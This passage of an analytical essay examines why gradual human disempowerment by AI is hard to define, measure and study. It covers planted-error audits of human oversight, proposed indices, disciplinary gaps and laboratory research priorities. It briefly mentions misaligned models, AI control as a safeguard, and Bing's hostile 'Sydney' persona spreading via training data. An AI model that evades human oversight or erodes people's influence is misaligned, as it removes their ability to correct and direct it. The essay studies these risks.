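The missing definition is the most serious of these obstacles, because without one a researcher can't even say what a perfect experiment would measure. For a single person a definition does exist. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers someone who repeatedly takes advice from an AI "oracle", and defines that person's disempowerment at time *t* as

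$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = V^{\mathrm{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\mathrm{beh}}_t\right]$$

Here *u*₀ is the person's original goals and *x*₀ is their starting situation. The first term is how well they could have done by those goals with no adviser. The second is how well they can expect to do by the same goals, given how they now behave. If someone could have scored 10 alone and can now expect 7, the index is 3. Good advice lowers the index. The definition deliberately excludes the case where the relationship changes the person's goals, which is left for later work.

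A society has no single *u*₀. Its members want incompatible things, and what they want changes with the culture, which *Gradual Disempowerment* argues AI systems will increasingly produce. A researcher who used the public's preferences as of 2026 as a fixed standard would have to count every later change of moral opinion as a loss, but updating the standard as preferences changed would leave no way to tell whether AI had changed them. Duvenaud ran into the same difficulty in trying to give "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" a testable meaning, which requires defining what it means for a group to want something and then working out what the group would otherwise have got.

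The lack of a method predates the worry about AI. Development programmes often organise women into groups to increase their power, yet *‘Power with:’ we know it’s important, but how do we measure it?*, a post from the international agricultural research partnership CGIAR, reports surprisingly few accepted measures of what a group can achieve together. Designing a measure also involves moral choices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that someone has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Given these difficulties, it is understandable that *Who's in Charge?* settled on an individual form of disempowerment that could be investigated, although the aim in principle was to measure every form.

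A thesis about an undefined quantity is hard to refute. Growing hardship is compatible with it, and so is growing comfort, because people could be comfortable while losing power, as a turkey is comfortable before slaughter. A commenter on Raymond Douglas's list of follow-up projects, who had written a separate post on remedies, admitted they could not hold in mind a coherent version of the thesis that matched the paper's claims. Critics who cannot pin down the thesis can hardly say what evidence would change their minds.

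Parts of the argument are easier to contest. Duvenaud described a conference where one speaker argued that competition between states squeezes welfare spending, and another participant responded with a game-theory model in which two rival powers keep spending on welfare. Neither the argument nor the model settles whether people will lose influence, but the speaker's claim was clear enough for someone to rebut.

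### Two agencies with the same adoption figure

Many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment start with how much people use AI, because firms and governments can count that. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that such figures don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may just be getting much more done. Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include telling the two apart, finding the tipping points beyond which influence is hard to recover, and testing which remedies work.

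An adoption figure can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows. Two benefits agencies each decide 100,000 claims a year and automate 80 per cent of the decisions. Staff at both agencies can look at any automated decision. An auditor secretly plants 200 wrong decisions in each agency to see what happens.

| Invented figures | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions automated | 80% | 80% |
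| Automated decisions that staff overrule | 5% | 0.1% |
| Planted errors that staff catch | 150 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| When an overruling takes effect | The same day | After the software supplier agrees |

A national survey of AI adoption would give both agencies the same score, even though people in Agency A still run the service with a machine's help and people in Agency B mostly sign what the machine produces. The overruling rate alone wouldn't prove this difference, since staff with an excellent system would rarely need to overrule it. The planted errors are stronger evidence, because the auditor knows those decisions are wrong.

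The post suggests this test for people who "rubber-stamp" an AI's decisions. A reply to it points out that auditors tend to plant the mistakes they can think of, and that institutions can fail in ways the test doesn't measure. Staff may spot an error and keep quiet for fear of liability, or the agency may identify the error but take months to act. Agency B would need both the third and last rows of the table.

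The post also suggests interviewing people who use AI in a particular job, asking them whether they feel disempowered, and checking whether they can predict what the system will do. Prediction matters because an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result. Formal measures of power roughly count how many different goals a person could reach. They need a supplement like this because someone holding a remote control for the universe with no labels on the buttons could in theory reach almost any goal, but would be nearly helpless.

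All of this describes staff, and a claimant might find Agency A just as indifferent as Agency B if A's officials overruled the machine mainly to refuse people. To extend the test from an office to a society, researchers would have to decide whose power to overrule machines counts, which again requires the missing definition. Still, a minister could learn something useful about each agency from the planted errors without waiting for philosophers to agree on that definition.

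### A dashboard and an unfinished index

A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, explains gradual disempowerment, displays three key indicators and collects recent news. Its stated purpose is to gather metrics of the influence AIs have over important functions of society. These metrics have the same adoption problem, since AI's influence can grow while people's shrinks, but it can also grow because people are using AI to get what they want. The site would be a reasonable source for the first row of the table above, but the other rows require information about what people could still change and how often they did.

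More imaginative indicators have a similar problem. As Duvenaud put it, "Good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment". He once suggested watching the rate of sexually transmitted disease, because a steep fall might mean that people had withdrawn into private virtual worlds. But it might also mean that public health measures had succeeded. He doubted even the share of national income that goes to humans, which seems a much more solid measure. In a future fight over welfare, human-machine hybrids would claim to be human, and if they won, the official share could stay high while the money went to them.

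At the time of the interview, some of his co-authors were trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They included Jan Kulveit and Deger Turan, the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus. They wanted to write concrete questions so that experts and skilled forecasters could express their disagreements in numbers instead of each having to write a paper. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, none of them about disempowerment. They covered how fast society takes up AI, readiness for human-level AI in 2030, and threats to democracy in the United States. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats indicators of how much influence people retain as still to be developed.

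The democracy index suggests that an agreed definition may be less essential than it seems, since political scientists don't agree on what democracy is either. The index combined 153 specific questions when Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* described it. One was whether a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. The index rises when forecasters think such events have become more likely. Readers who dislike the choice of questions can see them all and dispute each one.

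Something similar could work for human influence, and there is at least one question to start from. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* came out of a Forecasting Research Institute study of which questions AI experts find most informative about catastrophic risk. It turns a vague fear into a specific event with a deadline. The prediction market's estimate was 34 per cent, but that number deserves little weight because there was very little trading.

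### Kilian's earlier agenda

Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) proposed a plan for measuring structural risk before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. The plan starts with a map of how trust, power and incentives affect one another, from individuals up to states and the whole world. For example, a state that distrusts a rival might rush untested AI into its defences, which gives the rival more reason for distrust. The map would inform an index of structural risk, the index would set the starting conditions for computer simulations, and officials would play through the resulting scenarios in war games.

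The index has four parts: how fast AI is spreading, how far companies and armed forces have integrated it, whether governments are adopting and keeping to sensible policies, and how much people and organisations depend on it. Kilian would take much of the data from existing sources, such as the OECD and Stanford University's AI Index, and have experts judge the rest. Kilian would then put each measure on a common scale, say 1 to 100, and combine them into a total for a country or for the world. The simulations would be run thousands of times to show how simple rules for people, firms and states combine into results nobody intended.

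Kilian concedes that measuring structural risk "seems implausible", or at best difficult and imprecise, and defends rough proxies as better than nothing. That is fair, but a single total would hide a lot, including someone's decision about how many new safety laws make up for a given amount of new automation. The dependence score also counts heavier reliance on AI as a warning sign, so Agency A would look nearly as alarming as Agency B.

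Kilian first posted the paper in June 2024 and last revised it in May 2025. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary, dates the paper's publication in *AI & Society* to July 2025. In the revised version, the index was still an example with suggested data sources, and the simulations and war games were still proposals. No one appears to have calculated the index. Later work overlaps with the agenda but does not clearly derive from it. Metaculus's index of AI diffusion partly overlaps with the first two parts. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) works through two scenarios in which AI agents interact and classifies the risks it finds. This is closer to Kilian's mapping than to the measurement that was meant to follow.

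### Four projects from Douglas's list

The best reply to the claim that there is no method is the list Douglas posted on 29 May 2025. He described it as breadth over depth, and it ranges from answering the main counterarguments to designing tests of how well AI works alongside people. Much of this work needs no new technique. Douglas mostly names questions and leaves study design to whoever takes one up, so the designs below are only examples.

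Douglas wants someone to study several historical cases, including the largely bloodless decline of the British aristocracy, to see how power moved from one part of society to another as land stopped being the main source of wealth. For roughly 1830 to 1914, a historian could compare the share of national income that came from land with the share of ministers and members of parliament who came from landowning families. Records of bills that landowners opposed would also help. If landowners' political influence fell soon after their economic weight did, the case would support the claim that economic losses spread to politics. If they went on governing for generations, the claim would look weaker, or the spread would at least look much slower. The test would be only partial, because the aristocracy lost ground to other people, with whom it could bargain and intermarry.

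Douglas said that developing indicators was the project he most wished he could do himself, though he was making no effort to do it. The indicators should change when people lose influence but not when AI merely helps them. To find them, a researcher could collect adoption figures, overruling rates, results from planted errors and staff interviews from perhaps forty public offices. Independent judges who hadn't seen this data would use case histories to decide in which offices people were still in charge. A measure would be worth tracking if it sorted the offices much as the judges did, and did so again in a new set of offices; otherwise it could be dropped. Douglas adds that the set of indicators should allow for important things nobody can measure, and that governments may themselves have reasons to reduce human influence. Officials who know the indicator can also improve their score without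 improving anything else, for instance by overruling harmless decisions to fill a quota.

Simulated societies come closest to supplying the missing control group. Hundreds of AI agents can now interact in one experiment, and Douglas wants to know how ideas spread among them and how well the agents escape a bad arrangement that none of them can leave alone. A researcher could plant the same idea in half of several hundred otherwise identical populations, vary how much the agents gain by passing it on, and record every message to measure differences in how far the idea spreads. The result would be stronger evidence if it also appeared with a different underlying model, though it might still not hold for people. Duvenaud is enthusiastic about such experiments but calls them ridiculously oversimplified.

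The most ambitious item on the list is a theory of agents made of other agents. A state consists of citizens and influences what they want, while they influence what it does. Strengthening democracy acts in only one of those directions. Douglas hopes for an extension of game theory that could take agents apart and put them together at any scale. It might explain, for example, why the United States Constitution does not lead to the centralisation of power. The result would be a formal model or a proof, and would not require a survey. He expects the full version to be extremely hard, and his best guess is that people will have to wait for well-aligned AI to solve it. The view that researchers lack a method is correct for this one project.

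Douglas also promised at least one round of comments on the first ten plans of up to a page that anyone sent him, and said he would answer even scrappy ones if they concerned something on the list. In April 2026, nearly eleven months after he posted the offer, the count in his note on it was seven out of ten. He may have stopped updating the note, and nobody needed his comments to start. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), for instance, summarises a project from the research training programme MATS, with Douglas, Duvenaud, Kulveit and Krueger as mentors. But seven plans is a modest response to an offer of free advice on questions that he thought an undergraduate could tackle. If the lack of a method had been the main obstacle, a list of workable questions should have drawn more plans.

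## The view that no discipline owns the problem

Raymond Douglas's four projects call for a historian, a specialist in public offices, a computer scientist and a game theorist. Few people are more than one of these, which suggests that studies are also scarce because gradual disempowerment belongs to no academic discipline, so no one is responsible for studying it.

A discipline owns a problem when it trains people to work on it, reviews their papers, hires them and settles what counts as a result. Labour economics, for example, owns the question of how a minimum wage affects employment. A doctoral student who studies it finds a supervisor who has done similar work, referees who know the usual mistakes, and departments that will recognise the topic on a job application. Economists have disagreed about the answer for decades, but they largely agree on what a good study looks like. A student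 who wants to know whether automation makes governments less attentive to citizens, and whether less attentive governments then automate faster, must first persuade a department that the question counts as economics, political science or computer science. Kulveit and colleagues listed seven fields, from economics to anthropology, as examples of those the subject would probably have to draw on.

### Who could test which claim

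Most of the individual claims clearly belong to an existing discipline. Economists, for example, could test the claim that people will lose economic influence as AI does more of the work. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. People therefore do much of the producing and most of the buying, and their wages help pay for what they buy. Economists can check whether labour's share falls where firms adopt AI, and whether income from capital or the state makes up the difference.

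Economists have even modelled the extreme case. Nottingham explains in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the outcome in a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh depends on whether there is a limit to how complex economic tasks can get. If there is, machines eventually reach it and the share of income going to wages collapses; otherwise, people keep their share, at least at first. In the version that Kulveit and colleagues adapted for their only chart of wages, pay rises for a while and then collapses before machines can do everything, so a period of rising wages would not be much comfort.

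Political scientists could test the claim that states look after people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues treat mass schooling as one result of this need. A political scientist might object that a state that needs obedient workers may send them all to school without giving them any say in government. The title of one work Kulveit and colleagues cite, Agustina Paglayan's *Education or indoctrination?*, hints at this objection. Anyone testing the claim would therefore have to measure how much a state needs its citizens separately from how much influence they have.

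The claim about culture falls within sociology and the study of cultural evolution, which examines how ideas and practices compete to spread. If AI systems can produce ideas, pass them on and choose among them, harmful ideas could spread without people carrying them. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm was small.

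A common experiment in this field passes a story down a chain of people, each retelling it to the next, and records which parts survive. Researchers could replace some of the people with AI systems. If the mixed chains kept the same parts of the story as the all-human chains, that would weaken the idea that machines select for different things than people do.

Finally, computer scientists could test whether people can supervise the work they delegate to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely. Researchers could plant errors in the work and repeat the test as they gradually increase the number of automated decisions.

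| Claim | Field that could test it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People lose economic influence as AI does the work | Economics | Labour's share holds up where firms automate most, or other income replaces wages |
| States neglect people they do not need | Political science | Governments that stop needing citizens' taxes or service treat them just as well |
| Culture drifts away from human interests once AI systems spread it | Sociology and cultural evolution | Ideas that AI systems pass on are no worse for people than ideas that people pass on |
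| People cannot supervise what they delegate | Computer science | Supervisors catch the same share of errors as the volume grows |
| Losses in one system cause losses in the others | No single field | People who lose influence over one system gain it over another |

### The feedback between systems

Redistribution shows why the last row is difficult. Suppose AI takes most of the jobs, and the government taxes the profits and pays everyone a comfortable income. Citizens then depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer depends on them for revenue. It has leverage over people it once had to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a shift in the burden of protecting people, from the economy to the state. An economist who studied only household incomes would miss this change and could reasonably call the problem solved.

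A made-up calculation makes the difficulty more exact. Say that automation directly costs people 10 points of economic influence on some scale. Each point they lose in the economy costs them *a* points of political influence, and each point of political influence they lose costs them a further *b* points in the economy. If the effects shrink with each round, the total economic loss is

$$L = \frac{10}{1 - ab}$$

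With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, the loss is about 14 points, which is more than 10 but still limited. With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.9, the product is greater than 1, so the formula no longer applies. Each round of losses is larger than the one before, and the losses continue until something else stops them. If people who lose economic influence organise and win political influence instead, *a* is negative. With *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.6, the total loss is under 8 points.

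A political scientist could estimate *a* and an economist could estimate *b*, but neither has much professional reason to work out the product of the two, which determines whether the losses fade or keep growing. They could multiply their results only if they had measured influence in the same way and in comparable countries. Adding culture raises the number of links to estimate from two to six.

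Researchers do study the individual links. Political economists have long investigated how money buys policy. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence regulation and public attitudes. They also cite a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly* by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that a seemingly beneficial invention can leave people worse off if it helps less equal kinds of state outcompete others. But no discipline is responsible for studying the whole loop at a level of AI that would affect every part of it together.

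*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a February 2025 post by Jan Kulveit, describes how this gap appears in conversation. When Kulveit says that automation may weaken people economically, the other person answers that the state will redistribute. If Kulveit says the state may stop listening, they answer that democratic institutions and values will prevent that. If Kulveit says culture may drift, they answer that there may be an economic or political remedy. Kulveit thinks each answer is reasonable by itself, and has met this pattern particularly often among people who specialise in one of the systems. Other people retreat into the details of an economic model, such as whether machines will ever give better massages.

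Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously, and added that its spread across disciplines made it hard to sell in a grant proposal. Kulveit presents these as one advocate's impressions. An advocate can also mistake a sound objection for an evasion, and the political scientist who expects institutions to cope may be right. Still, the responses Kulveit describes are roughly what we would expect if specialists in each field had learned to treat the systems that other fields study as fixed.

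The philosopher Dan Williams takes a similar view of AI in general. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, Williams said that the subject does not suit "hyper-specialized inquiry", because anyone who studies the economics of AI soon has to ask about politics and public opinion. Williams pointed out that the early Industrial Revolution was a great period for polymaths, but added that with so many interacting effects, it is hard to be confident about any of them.

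### What a sociologist would have asked for

A machine-learning conference published the final version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, so sociologists and historians of technology probably had little part in reviewing it. They might have made the same criticism as Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, who concluded in August 2026 that both the paper and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks use the social sciences "only superficially".

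Jedlička's main complaint is that every feedback loop in both accounts makes matters worse and none slows the process down. That amounts to assuming that *a* is positive in the calculation above. Jedlička doubts this, because people who lose out to machines have historically tended to fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between people who make their living from the AI industry and people it has displaced.

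People also react to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, layoffs that voters blame on AI could start a backlash even if bad management was the real cause. In Jedlička's most original suggestion, the "social singularity", society might respond so strongly to the expected arrival of extremely capable AI that it redirects or stops the technology before it arrives.

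Jedlička also doubts that the process would look the same everywhere. An early decision can commit an industry for generations, as when Britain set a standard railway track width by law in 1846, and decisions about whether to release AI models openly may do the same. The European Union has strong protections for workers and strict AI rules, the Chinese Communist Party controls both the economy and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore considers several paths at different speeds more likely than the "global and permanent" loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

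Personal attachments could divide people further. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment in which young children bonded within days with a robot that could not speak, and turned to it for comfort when their mothers were away. Some people who grow up with such companions may defend AI, while others may resent it for limiting their freedom. Psychologists have found that people often try to regain a freedom they feel is threatened.

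Part of this criticism is unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check, and they give reasons why they might not. They also mention revolution, though Jedlička objects that they deal with it quickly by assuming that AI-equipped security forces could prevent one. The historical examples are not very reassuring. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and those workers at least had labour that somebody still wanted.

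The criticism is stronger on timing. People may resist while employers and armies still need them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* barely discusses how that period would go. Researchers could test whether places where AI displaced more workers had more strikes, and whether the strikes changed how firms used AI. That would at least help show whether *a* is positive or negative.

Jedlička does not carry out such a study, and the critique contains no new data. Jedlička uses sociology to ask better questions about the subject but does not answer them. Jedlička accepts that the critique does not give a full procedure for building scenarios or specify the conditions under which each mechanism would matter most, and also allows that events might follow the gradual account for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them.

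### How funders treat proposals that cross disciplines

Kulveit's remark about grant proposals can be compared with data. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) used anonymised records from the Australian Research Council of all 18,476 proposals to its main scheme for basic research between 2010 and 2014, including the rejected ones, which most earlier studies of the question had lacked. Applicants had to choose their project's fields from a list of 1,238 and say what percentage of the project belonged to each.

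The three researchers, who are biologists, turned these percentages into a score using a measure that ecologists apply to the variety of species in a habitat. A proposal in one field scores 0. The score rises towards 1 as the project divides its effort more evenly among fields that are further apart, so biologists working with artists score higher than biochemists working with geneticists. Their fitted line gives the chance of funding at each score:

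$$P(\text{funded}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1.355 + 0.403 \times \text{score}}}$$

The chance of funding is about 20 per cent for a proposal in a single field and about 15 per cent for proposals that combine the most fields. The pattern appeared in nearly every field and held when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the number of investigators and the type of university.

They did not settle on a cause. Reviewers may know only part of what an interdisciplinary proposal covers, but such proposals may also be less focused, or weaker on average. Gabriele Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, favours the first explanation and argues that a specialist may be poorly equipped to judge how a project plans to combine its parts. A plan for studying disempowerment could run into this problem if it were sent to economists, political scientists and machine-learning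 researchers. Each might approve of the part in their own field and find the rest either obvious or odd.

Even so, the penalty is too small to explain much. Out of a hundred proposals, funders would accept about fifteen instead of twenty, which would make the field somewhat smaller but not nearly empty. The effect could be larger if researchers expect rejection and never apply. Bromham and colleagues mention that possibility, but their data cover only submitted proposals. The figures also come from one national funder more than a decade ago, while much of the money for AI safety comes from private foundations that need not sort applications by discipline.

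### The case that the work exists under other names

If most of the claims belong to existing disciplines, researchers in those disciplines may already be studying them. This is the most serious challenge to the idea that structural risk is neglected, because the research could exist even though few people use the phrase "gradual disempowerment".

Scholars have studied rentier states since at least 1987, when Beblawi and Luciani published *The Rentier State in the Arab World*. They ask what happens to politics when a government does not need its taxpayers, a question central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Public administration researchers have studied for decades how police officers, teachers and welfare staff use their discretion, which automation would remove. Other researchers study surveillance by authoritarian governments, or how people vote after machines take over local jobs.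 Researchers on algorithmic decision-making examine software that helps decide who gets a job, a benefit or bail.

These researchers have archives, court records and survey data, which much of the writing on gradual disempowerment lacks. They also have critics who know the material.

The best-known version of this challenge from within computer science comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes inventing a method from turning it into products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations learning to use them. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines.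 In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

This view is compatible with continued progress in AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect gradual effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing quickly.

They also expect people to remain necessary, because once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people move to work that machines do not yet do. They predict that more and more of that work will consist of telling AI systems what is wanted and keeping them under control. They agree with Kulveit and colleagues that requiring a person to approve every decision rarely lasts, because the person starts approving decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. But they conclude that firms will turn to audits, monitoring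 and automatic cut-offs, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

Competition does not alarm Narayanan and Kapoor much either. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all once cut corners on safety to keep up with rivals, until regulation made them pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say this has worked badly for social media, because it is hard to prove which harms the platforms caused and regulators have been slow. Gradual disempowerment would raise a similar problem, because nobody could easily trace a government's declining interest in its citizens to one company's product, the way they could trace a boiler explosion to a steamboat's owner.

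Narayanan and Kapoor still take structural risks seriously. They rank inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance, a weaker press and democratic decline well above the catastrophes that most AI safety researchers worry about, though they doubt that these structural risks would threaten humanity's existence. They have also done concrete work. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes an examination of 78 election deepfakes, an analysis of why AI will not automatically make lawyers cheaper, and measurements of how reliable AI agents are.

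### Whether that work covers the case in question

The severe outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment* depend on AI that can replace nearly all human labour, including that of officials and soldiers. Research that uses another name for the problem fills the gap only if it covers AI this capable.

Research on rentier states can show what follows when a state loses one reason to care about its citizens, its need for their taxes. It doesn't cover a state that has lost every such reason, since even an oil-rich government still needs officials and soldiers. Losing all of these reasons might be far worse than the sum of the separate losses, because a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd even when the crowd pays no tax.

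Work on algorithmic decision-making has a similar limit. It usually looks at one service at a time, with judges, journalists and elected politicians still in place. If software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, a court may overturn the decision. Researchers can learn a lot from how often that happens, but they learn much less about what would happen if the court, the newspaper and the ministry all relied on similar software.

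Narayanan and Kapoor consider the case and reject it. They argue that human labour would still be needed even if machines could one day do every task people do now, because people would by then be doing something else. They decline to look much further ahead, comparing such predictions to foreseeing computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they consider a separate subject, although Kulveit and colleagues think a state's need for soldiers is one of the main things that has protected ordinary people.

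In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference keynote, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is right unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. That may answer people who predict an overnight collapse in employment, but the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on one. It applies equally if the last important jobs disappear over forty years.

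The wider debate about jobs mostly stops short of this case too. A Carnegie Endowment review divides participants into the alarmed, the patient and the excited, and places Narayanan and Kapoor among the patient. Even the alarmed expect AI to replace only a large portion of white-collar work over roughly the next decade.

The clearest exception is in economics. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines take over every task. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz went a little further in an earlier paper and considered whether people whose labour had lost its value might become too weak to defend their property rights. That would be a political consequence of an economic change, and so one link in the loop. But a model of wages cannot show whether or why a government would still protect those people.

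Several established literatures address structural risk from AI, so the claim that nobody works on it is false. But few people study what happens to institutions when AI can do nearly all the work, and fewer still study how the changes would affect one another. How much this gap matters depends partly on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about labour. If people always find other work that institutions need, the neglected case will never arise, and existing research covers most of what is worth knowing. Their historical evidence supports a slow transition better than it supports a permanent need for people, and they say they do not know what comes after the world they describe.

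A political scientist could start without settling that question. Some Gulf monarchies have oil revenue, a largely foreign workforce and foreign recruits in their security forces, so they depend on their citizens in fewer ways than an oil state that employs and recruits its own. Comparing how the two kinds of government treat their citizens could suggest whether the losses simply add up or make one another worse. Foreign soldiers can still refuse orders or go home, so even this comparison would not cover full replacement.

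## Whether laboratories and universities reward the work

Studies may be scarce because neither universities nor frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, reward people for doing them. A political scientist who wanted to compare the Gulf monarchies, for example, would need an employer that valued the answer, and these are the most likely employers. They need to be considered separately because the companies are concerned with their products, while university departments are concerned with publications and grants.

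### What Google DeepMind left out

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published its plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, AI that can match highly skilled people at a wide range of work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides the dangers into four areas. The first two are misuse, where the user is the adversary, and misalignment, where the AI system is. The third is mistakes, which involve no adversary. For example, a system running a power grid might overload a line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance. The fourth is structural risk, in the strict sense of harm that no change to a single person or system would have prevented.

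The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, should make severe ones much less likely. It leaves out structural risks because the category is much bigger, each risk often needs its own approach, and a developer can do less about them, since they often call for new norms or institutions. These reasons concern who can act, not how likely or serious the harm is.

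Allan Dafoe, one of the plan's thirty authors, co-wrote the 2019 article that named structural risk, so Google DeepMind is very unlikely to have overlooked it.

The exclusion follows partly from the plan's design. It groups risks that share a remedy, so risks that share none are left over. It also treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it favours measures that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods. A new international institution would not meet that criterion, even if the world badly needed one.

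The plan does describe technical work and governance as two halves of the picture, and it states that some of the technical work should help with structural risks too. If developers learn to train a model towards any target they choose, governments can hold models to loosely worded standards. In the imaginary tax service, parliament could require the software to hear appeals with an open mind, and developers could train it to do so. That would help taxpayers with a grievance, but it would not give the finance ministry a new reason to care whether people had jobs.

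### Means, usefulness and embarrassment

Google DeepMind's stated reason for holding back is that a developer lacks the means to act. A company might also hold back because the work does not improve a model, or because the findings could count against its product. If companies merely gain nothing from the research, outside funders could pay for it, but if they fear the results, outsiders would also need data that the companies would rather not share.

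The evidence that laboratories lack the means to fix the problem is mostly Google DeepMind's own claim. The claim is plausible, because if a laboratory refused to sell to employers who were replacing their staff, those employers would probably buy from a competitor. But a laboratory that cannot fix the problem can still measure it, because it can see much of what its customers hand over to AI. Anthropic, at least, treats it as an open question whether it is powerless. Its chief economist, Peter McCrory, told a forum at Harvard that the economics team wanted to test whether the company could steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," McCrory said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

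There is better evidence that companies favour research that makes their products more useful. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and asked whether each approach would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its systems more useful. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving how models learn from human feedback, a technique that began as a safety measure and also made chatbots more helpful.

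Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns what goes wrong when AI systems interact. Interactions between simpler programs have already caused harm: in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another in ways that helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would benefit from AI agents that cooperate well, so low commercial value can't explain the missing papers. A better explanation is that when several systems cause a failure together, neither the public nor a regulator can easily hold one company responsible, whereas the developer of a single failed system is easy to identify. Responsibility is similarly hard to assign for almost any structural risk.

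The count is weaker evidence against the laboratories than it seems. It missed relevant work at Google DeepMind, which has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, partly because the search relied on words in titles and on the first author's employer. It also found no papers on "control", which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up control if outsiders showed it was promising. Nine months after the period they studied, control was the second line of defence against misalignment in Google DeepMind's plan. So a laboratory can take up a neglected subject quickly, at least when the subject offers a technique for handling a model.

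### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared companies with universities on a larger scale in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They gathered 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "bias", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. A language model sorted them into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, multi-agent safety, interpretability, policy and governance, and privacy and security.

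Companies do not neglect safety as a whole. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers and found that safety made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. But the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly of models they had not yet released. Policy and the effects of released products stayed a low priority.

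To measure work on those later effects, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for keywords on high-risk subjects. They found about 67 papers from companies (4 per cent of the companies' total output) and 217 from universities (6 per cent of theirs). The last column below divides the university count by the company count.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
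|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Audits, documentation and standards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

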